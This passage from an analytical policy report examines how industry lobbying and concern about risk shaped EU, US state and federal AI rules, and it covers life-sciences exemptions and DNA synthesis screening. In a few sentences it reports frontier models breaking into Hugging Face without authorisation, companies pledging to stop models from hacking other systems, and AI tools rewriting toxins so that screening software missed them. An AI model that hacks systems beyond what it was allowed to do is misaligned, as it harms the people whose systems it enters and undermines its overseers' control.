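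Concern about risk better explains why the EU adopted rules for general-purpose models, while industry interests better explain how much those rules were weakened. Foreign ownership of the models made the rules easy to propose, but they would not have become law without alarm about what the models could do, and a strict text had been proposed before Europe had a developer worth protecting. The Commission's review of the 10^25 threshold could show which force is stronger now. Mistral's largest models have probably passed that level, so a higher threshold would free a European company, along with many others, from the rules attached to it. If the Commission raises the threshold because models of that size have proved harmless, that would support the risk explanation. If it raises the threshold after more French lobbying and without such evidence, Stigler's theory would explain the decision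 better.

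## How have frontier developers shaped American rules?

France turned against binding rules on models once it had a developer to protect, but California regulated frontier developers even though it had hosted them from the start. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. The state's legislature passed a strict bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and a milder one in 2025, which became the first American law on frontier models.

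### Two California bills

Scott Wiener, the state senator for San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. SB 53 keeps the compute threshold, but its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) |
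|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm; penalties up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | No duty of care; fines up to $1 million per violation |
| Testing | Test before release, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a testing plan and a summary of the results |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
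| Shutdown | A working way to shut the model down, in place before training starts | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The most important difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is liability. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided whether a developer's precautions were good enough. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its own safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, and to follow it. The state can fine a company that breaks its plan, but it would struggle to fine one that follows a weak plan. The law does require every plan to address certain subjects, such as how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects the model from theft.

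The maximum penalties also differ greatly. If the computation for training a model cost $200 million, the developer could have been fined up to $20 million for a first violation of SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But the larger penalty would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company for a missed report even if nobody was harmed.

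Before SB 53 passed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety policies roughly like the ones it requires. The law largely starts from the companies' policies, as some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed had feared.

### Which companies took which side

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should deal with national security risks. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply, said California should probably pass the bill. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading developers signed a letter supporting it, most of them against their employer's position.

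In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener asking for changes to the bill, especially limits on the state's power to punish a developer before any catastrophe had happened. In August legislators limited that power, dropped a planned new agency for frontier models and removed the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements. Wiener said the amendments addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. This is unusually good evidence that a company influenced a bill's text, because Anthropic asked in writing, the changes followed within weeks and the sponsor acknowledged the connection.

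Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill are harder to establish. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. Mistral made a similar argument in Europe. Near the top of the message, Newsom noted that California was home to most of the world's leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry's importance in mind.

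Governor Gavin Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the weeks before he vetoed SB 1047, which suggests that he objected to this bill and not to AI law in general. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist who feared it would harm open-source research. Industry pressure probably contributed to the veto, but it is unclear whether it was enough by itself.

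After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including Li, for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistle-blowers, and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around those recommendations. An earlier draft of the bill had required outside audits from 2030, but legislators deleted that requirement in September 2025, shortly before the final vote.

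Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's frontier AI bill, in September 2025. OpenAI had written to Governor Newsom in August, urging him to treat a company as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. The final text met a small part of this request by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the bill. OpenAI and Meta welcomed the law after Newsom signed it.

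### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former software engineer, and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

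Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amended version borrows most of its language from California's SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is much shorter than California's, and added a new office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the amended law but repeated that they wanted a federal one.

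This is a bigger retreat than anything legislators did to SB 1047 before its veto, and it happened after legislators had voted, when the bill was before Governor Hochul. Technology companies had lobbied her for changes. But she could also reasonably argue that matching rules in two large states were better than different ones, and President Trump had just threatened to sue states over their AI laws.

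Illinois passed a frontier law in the spring of 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right place to start. Because the laws share this basic form, the companies avoid most of the cost of satisfying different regulators. Differences of detail still matter. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have often stopped legislation.

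Democrats control the government in all three states. That may explain more than the local economy does, since California and New York have large technology industries but Illinois has no major frontier developer.

### The campaign against state laws

Most large technology companies would rather have one federal law than many state ones, and some would accept a federal law that contained very little. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticized the ban in *The New York Times* as too blunt. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

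Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the effort to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Her state had recently passed a law protecting musicians against AI copies of their voices, and Nashville's music industry wanted to keep it. A region's economic base did shape American AI policy in this case, but the industry was country music, and the senator voted against what Silicon Valley wanted.

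Trump tried another route on 11 December 2025, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. The president can't repeal a state law by order, so the plan depends on judges agreeing with him or on Congress passing a statute.

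### Federal bills in 2026

Senior officials in Washington began to speak quite differently about AI after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that the White House had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. No lobbying campaign explains the change, although the announcement itself could be counted as lobbying.

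The first result was an order, signed by Trump, asking companies to voluntarily share previews of powerful models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies influenced it.

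On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, frontier developers would accept federal duties, and in return states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years.

The federal draft's duties were heavier than California's in at least one respect, since developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists provisions on transparency, reports of critical safety incidents, whistleblower protection, and independent verification organizations, which sound much like the private overseers Dean Ball proposed. The draft would also have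 written into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). It followed California's template in setting the revenue threshold at $500 million.

The scope of the preemption matters more than its length. *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the preemption would not apply after a model is deployed or to state laws of general applicability, so laws on companion chatbots, for example, would survive. The preemption could displace the three states' frontier AI laws. The draft does not directly cover most companies that merely use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Frontier developers would therefore have been the bill's main targets and the main beneficiaries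 of its preemption clause.

Few groups liked the bargain. House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported, and unions and consumer advocates also objected. Many in the industry favoured the preemption, but some conservatives opposed the bill, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because the preemption was too sweeping.

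On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, with cosponsors including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Trahan. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would set duties that increase with a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors say uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules. Restrepo thought in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) that it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI.

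The Senate's negotiators went further. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a bill that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. Stan (2026) describes these terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarising a Reuters report whose sources were two Senate aides, a person familiar with the talks and a lobbyist taking part in them. The bill would also override state AI laws.

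Two of SB 1047's main ideas, a duty of care and a bar on releasing unsafe models, were back under discussion two years after Newsom's veto, this time with Republican leaders taking part. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a dominant industry gets the rules it wants. But no text was public in September, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test and verify their models. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators again disagreed about how far to go, although the bill remained the most likely route to a law in 2026.

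### The White House agreement

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also accept outside evaluations and will have an independent committee of each company's board review reports on the controls.

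The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He still opposes legislation, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technology had overtaken the principles in an earlier House report on AI. In the same week, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about the security of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face, which weakens the case for self-policing.

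Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed a step towards self-regulation but thought many questions about frontier AI remained open.

The companies wanted different things from the meeting. Amodei had been the most vocal advocate of slowing frontier development, and afterwards he repeated that AI carried "very real risks". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the other companies, said innovation and safety did not conflict. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement a start.

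This agreement comes closer than any other American measure of 2026 to an industry writing its own rules. The signatories are the regulated companies, the duties are similar to what several of them already did, and nobody can fine them for breaking their commitments. It may also have weakened the case for a statute, since senators could now hear that the companies had already agreed to audits.

Without a federal law, courts may end up doing some of the regulating. A class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law in the Hugging Face incident. According to Duball, the plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that the models' autonomy is no defence.

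### Money in the 2026 midterms

The split between developers is clearest in election spending, where the two camps paid for rival campaigns. Both used super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and its other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First, another network, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan,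 2026). They spent most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

More than a quarter of the money went to one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear vote for light regulation. Bores later told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

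The table lists the main contests, with figures from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) and, for New York, from Stan.

| Race | AI-funded spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: about $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
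| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
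| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group in neither network, paid for an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI but warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. The group's candidate lost there too.

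Most Republicans with support from either camp lost, but this is weak evidence about AI because Democrats did very well overall and won control of Congress. The ballot measures are better evidence of a backlash, since according to Stan, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thinks that opposition to data centres helped to decide key races. Opposing a data centre because of its noise and electricity use is different from supporting model audits, though the same politicians will hear both messages.

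The AI super PAC Leading the Future had anticipated the backlash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to hostility from both parties. By then, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left from a fund of around $100 million.

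Backing a candidate who is certain to win can still earn a donor goodwill. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency groups also backed certain winners, to reward loyal politicians and improve the groups' own win rate. Those groups spent $170 million, more than twice as much as the AI groups. About half the money spent by Fairshake, the largest crypto network, went to candidates who lost, and White argues that the network has lost much of its power to frighten Congress. Some AI donors seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

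The $79 million is also less than half of the $180 million that Campaign Legal Center counted in donations. Part of the difference is unspent money, running costs and spending on state races. Another part is hard to trace because Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, which will give their objections to preemption more weight. But Trump can veto any bill, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. A compromise would probably have to include some preemption to win his signature and some enforceable duties to win Democratic votes. The developers who most want preemption may therefore have to accept stricter duties to get it.

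### Exemptions for banks, insurers and health providers

Developers are not the only companies with an interest in American AI law. Colorado passed a use-based law in May 2024 that covered AI systems making important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law treated several local industries differently:

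- Insurers counted as compliant if they were already subject to Colorado's separate law on discrimination by insurance algorithms.
- Banks and credit unions counted as compliant if their own regulators had rules on such AI that were at least as strict and required regular audits for discrimination.
- Health providers were exempt where an AI system only made a recommendation and a clinician had to act on it, unless the system was high-risk.

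The arrangement for banks applied only if equivalent rules existed, so it is more of a substitution than a favour. The health exemption has weaker conditions. It relies on clinicians to catch biased recommendations, which busy ones may miss. Similarly, under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, insurers and federally insured banks that obey their own sector's rules are largely exempt from the ban on discriminatory AI.

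These clauses resemble Europe's machinery carve-out, and their defenders make the same argument about double regulation. They don't fit Ball's prediction about older industries, which in Colorado mostly won exemptions from the law instead of using it to hold back technology companies.

Colorado's law never took effect in its original form. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations, and in August 2025 legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop it, and the Justice Department joined the case, as Trump's December order had foreshadowed. In May legislators replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new version drops the duty of care and the mandatory impact assessments, but keeps the duties to tell people when AI plays a part in a decision, explain a refusal and offer a human review. Because the heaviest duties are gone,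 the exemptions now matter much less.

Colorado's exemptions don't affect the risks from frontier models. The frontier laws have no similar exemptions for banks or hospitals, because those institutions don't train frontier models.

### Did industry prevent rules, change them or ask for them?

Developers did all three at different times, but the evidence is strongest that they changed the rules. Legislators rewrote parts of SB 1047 at Anthropic's request. RAISE lost its ban on risky releases, and its maximum fines fell by 90%, between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. In both cases, companies objected to a strict text and a milder one followed. The changes removed provisions that let a regulator or a court second-guess a developer's judgement, and left almost only disclosure requirements.

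The main evidence that industry prevented rules is the veto of SB 1047, which other opponents of the bill also sought. At the federal level, developers have had less success than their reputation suggests. The companies that wanted preemption have not got it from Congress, despite several attempts under a friendly president. The deadlock in Congress has also spared them federal duties, which may be nearly as good as a victory for a company that opposes all regulation. But the deadlock has many causes, including disagreements among Republicans, objections to preemption from unions and Democrats, and Trump's dislike of legislation.

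Anthropic asked for rules and funded candidates who supported them. The design of SB 53 counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to burden its competitors, since the revenue threshold spares every start-up that might challenge it and the law also covers much richer companies. A better criticism is that Anthropic endorsed a law that required little beyond what it already did. It was more cautious about SB 1047, which would have required more.

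The economic explanation assumes that "large technology companies" share one interest, but in America they have at least two. A developer that thinks its product is dangerous, or sells itself as the careful one, wants different rules from an investor with shares in dozens of start-ups. This disagreement probably helped SB 53 become law, because legislators could point to a leading local company that supported the bill. If all the developers had lobbied against it together, as Google, Meta and OpenAI did against SB 1047, Newsom might well have vetoed it too.

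None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The milder laws moved away from the public interest only if SB 1047 served it better, and independent experts disagreed about that at the time. The incidents of July 2026 have strengthened the case for the stricter bill, as the Senate's return to a duty of care suggests, but Newsom could not have known about them in 2024.

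## What has the life-sciences industry done to AI rules?

People who say that EU rules suit European industry usually mean makers of drugs and medical devices. Device makers lobbied through the spring of 2026 to be exempted from the AI Act's direct requirements, but failed. Drug makers had less need to lobby because the Act barely affects how they discover medicines. Neither group seems to have had much influence on the rules for general-purpose models. AI models that work directly with DNA and proteins are largely not covered by AI law on either side of the Atlantic.

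### AI in medical devices

Software that reads a scan and flags a possible tumour is a medical device in EU law, even without hardware. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers it, and the related In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples such as blood. Makers of all but the least risky devices need approval from a notified body. To get it, a company has to show with clinical evidence that the device works. It also has to monitor the device after sale.

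A device that needs that approval also falls under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing's guide, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, explains that this classification is automatic and that only a narrow group of self-certified devices may avoid it.

Suppose a company sells software that detects skin cancer from photographs. Device law requires evidence that the software finds cancer reliably. Under the AI Act, the company would also have to check whether its training photographs included enough dark skin, make the software keep automatic logs, and design it so that a doctor can overrule it. A careful device assessment might catch a shortage of dark skin in the photographs anyway, and the two sides disagree mainly about how often that would happen.

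The device makers' association, MedTech Europe, wanted the AI requirements to apply to its members only through device law. It made this case to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, together with COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging equipment, and DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies. Writing for MedTech Europe in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026) argued that a company that makes software for spotting cancer in tissue samples must already prove that the software works in patients, so a separate assessment of the AI would repeat the work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

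Olbrechts also conceded to the critics that moving the AI requirements into device law through later legislation and standards could leave a period when neither law clearly applied, and that not every notified body has staff who can assess AI. The lack of AI expertise would be a problem whichever law applied, but the possible gap between the laws is a good reason to delay the move until the replacement rules exist.

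The Commission had already taken the industry's side. On 16 December 2025, less than a month after proposing the omnibus, it published the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a revision of device law that would also amend the AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the proposal would move both device laws to Section B of the Act's product list, where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. In return, according to Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, the Commission would have to take those requirements into account when it wrote detailed rules under the MDR. In its *AI in healthcare policy paper* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the Commission's health proposals because they reflected the recommendations of its own council of health executives. As a lobby group, it has an interest in taking credit, but the proposal does match its recommendations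 on this point.

Device makers therefore entered the final omnibus talks in a stronger position than machinery makers. The Commission had proposed exempting devices but not machinery, and Parliament wanted to exempt everybody. Yet device makers got the worse deal. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributed the difference to "sustained pressure from Germany" on behalf of industrial AI, and said that the governments had got the parallel requirements they insisted on for devices.

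| What device makers wanted | What the omnibus gave them |
|---|---|
| AI requirements only through device law | No. Both laws apply |
| More time | Yes. The high-risk rules start in August 2028, a year later than planned |
| No duplicate requirements | Perhaps. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act duties can give way to equivalent ones in product law |

MedTech Europe (2026) described the delay as one of its key recommendations and counted it as two years, taking August 2026 as the old date. Lift and toy makers got the same delay, so it is weak evidence of the device lobby's own strength. The third row may matter more. The omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the Commission the power to lift duplicated duties. Device makers probably stand to gain more from this than most, because device law is among the most demanding on the list.

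Much of this fits poorly with the usual account of Europe, in which companies used to technical files and inspections find a similar AI law easy to live with. Device makers objected to the similarity because they already had one set of files and inspections and didn't want to pay for a second. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimated that the machinery exemption would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs, and protested that device makers, 95% of them small or growing companies, had been left with overlapping rules. That figure is a lobby group's upper limit, and it is hard to reconcile with the arrangements that already let companies combine the two sets of checks.

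It is unclear why machinery got the exemption and medical devices did not. Germany's device association, BVMed, lobbied for it too, so a lack of German interest can't be the whole explanation. The chancellor's public promise to industry probably helped machinery. Governments may also have found it easier to refuse device makers because device law was already being revised and the question would come up again.

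The proposed move to Section B has come back in the revision of the EU's medical device rules. Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The same day TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies that earn money from independent tests, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such tests could create new risks for patients. The warning suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B. The full Parliament and the governments still have to agree, and the governments refused the same change in May.

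### AI for discovering and testing drugs

The AI Act's list of product laws leaves out medicines law, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't mention drug discovery, so an AI system that proposes new molecules is not high-risk under the Act. The most likely reason is the older legal division that also put cars in Section B. The drafters started from the laws that use the CE mark, which medicines don't carry because a regulator authorises each one after reviewing its trials.

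Drug makers can also rely on two general exemptions, which the law firm Pinsent Masons sets out:

- Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that somebody develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service.

The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the omnibus left this limit in place.

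A company that predicts which molecules will stick to a cancer protein, and uses the results only in its own laboratories, is exempt from the Act under Article 2(6). A company developing a diagnostic tool for hospitals is exempt under Article 2(8) until it starts selling the tool or testing it on real patients. Clinical trials are harder to classify, because an AI system that picks doses for trial patients serves research but also affects real people, and it may count as a medical device.

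The drug makers' federation, EFPIA, has argued for a broad reading of the research exemption. According to Inside Privacy's *EFPIA issues statement on application of the AI Act*, EFPIA said in April 2024 that AI tools for drug research are exempt because research is their only use, and that other AI in drug development is generally not high-risk. It added that existing law already governs how companies develop medicines, and backed the approach of the medicines regulators, who were extending their existing methods to AI. In a later report, *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle*, EFPIA asked the Commission and the European Medicines Agency to clarify how far the exemption goes, including for clinical trials, which suggests that EFPIA did not write it.

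The dates also make it unlikely that this lobbying produced the wording. The Commission's 2021 draft had no general exemption for research. The Council's position of December 2022 contained nearly the present Article 2(6). Parliament's position of June 2023 contained nearly the present Article 2(8), including the limit on real-world testing. EFPIA issued its statement on 22 April 2024, after Parliament had voted for the final Act, so it was interpreting a text that it could no longer change much.

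Drug makers may still have influenced the exemption. It appeared halfway through the drafting, when changes are most likely to be the work of lobbyists, and EFPIA could have asked for it earlier, in private. But the exemption covers every science, and universities had at least as much reason to want it. Even if drug makers did ask for it, they gained little, since most of their research tools would have fallen outside the high-risk rules anyway.

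### Models trained on biological data

A chatbot might help someone make a pathogen by explaining laboratory methods, and the EU's code of practice requires the developers of the largest models to assess that risk. Other models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of mainly from text, and can propose a new protein or predict what a mutation will do. In 2025 researchers used one of them, Evo, to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory.

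Those viruses can't infect people. As a precaution, Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals or plants from the training data, though no law required them to.

A developer of such a model can avoid every part of the AI Act that might apply. The Commission's working test for a general-purpose model includes the ability to generate language, which a protein model lacks. Exceeding the Commission's computing threshold isn't enough to qualify. ESM3, a protein model that the American start-up EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the general-purpose threshold. The Commission's power to place smaller models in the systemic-risk tier doesn't cover protein models either, because it applies only to general-purpose models.

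The use-based rules don't cover the model either, because designing proteins isn't on the list of high-risk uses and the model isn't part of a regulated product such as a lift or a scanner. If the developer built it only for science, Article 2(6) exempts it from the whole Act. That exemption depends on what the developer intended, so while it spares drug companies some pointless paperwork, it also exempts a model that could help to redesign a toxin.

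The duties on chatbot developers offer some protection against attackers without training, who would need a chatbot to operate the biological model, but not against a trained biologist who downloads an open model and runs it without a chatbot.

American law has much the same gap. California's SB 53 covers only models designed for general use, and its compute threshold is a hundred times what ESM3 used. Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. ESM3 exceeded this lower threshold, but the order no longer applies.

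It is hard to blame the life-sciences industry for a gap that exists in both the EU and the US, and there is no sign that drug makers asked for it. The EU lawmakers who wrote the rules on general-purpose models were thinking about chatbots. American security officials, in a country with a larger drug industry than Europe's, did consider biological models and wrote a threshold for them. The EU may now do a little more. The Commission's proposed Biotech Act would set up an advisory group to monitor threats, including AI models in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. This monitoring would not require anyone to test the models.

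### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A dangerous DNA sequence designed on a computer does no harm until someone makes it. Most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. Screening can therefore stop an attacker whichever AI model produced the design. Screening has weak points, though. Some laboratories can make DNA on their own benchtop machines, and Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that some screening software missed them. Updated software then caught most of them.

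In the US, screening began as a voluntary industry practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* traces it to software that private companies developed in the mid-2000s. The government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010. According to the US health department's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by ASPR, the White House's framework of April 2024 made screening a condition of federal money for life-sciences research. Researchers with such funding could buy DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that met the framework's requirements, but buyers without federal money could still use companies that did no screening.

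In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, by early August. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published a letter in June 2026 noting that more than 400 days had passed without a clear sign of a new one. The Congressional Research Service could not tell in July whether one had been issued, according to Legis1 (2026). The same report found that no single federal law enforces biosecurity, apart from the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work with listed pathogens and toxins.

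The EU has had less than that. In its proposal for the Biotech Act, the European Commission says national screening rules differ or don't exist. The act would introduce common screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and benchtop machines. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *European biotech act* (2026) presents the act mostly as a way to make European biotechnology more competitive through simpler rules and easier finance. The security duties are therefore part of a law meant to help the industry.

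| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Position in mid-2026 | No common duty to screen | A condition of federal research funding, under a framework awaiting replacement |
| Proposed law | Biotech Act, December 2025 | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, January 2026 |
| Whom it would bind | Suppliers of certain high-risk products and benchtop machines | All gene synthesis companies, through Commerce Department rules |

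The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) comes from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat who later negotiated over frontier models. According to Bergeson and Hutton's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would require companies to screen both sequences and customers.

Much of the American industry wants regulation here. EBRC (2025), a partnership of public and private bodies in engineering biology, asked the White House for a framework the government could enforce. An open letter reposted by HEAL Security supports mandatory screening and record-keeping, and notes that many of the largest suppliers already do both. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* finds that economic interests, security and industry expertise all support universal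 screening.

DNA suppliers probably want a legal duty to screen because of the cost of screening. A company that screens pays for staff and software, delays some orders, and may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A legal duty would remove the rival's advantage. Stigler would recognise this as companies using regulation against competitors, while Carpenter and Moss would reply that it isn't capture, since the public gains too. If the suppliers succeed, industry influence will have closed a gap in the rules. But DNA suppliers are a small part of the life sciences, and the drug companies that buy from them may care more about speed. EFPIA's *Strengthening Europe’s biotechnology ecosystem through a competitive and coherent Biotech Act* (2026) emphasises a clear and workable law that attracts investment.

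### The American industry without an AI Act

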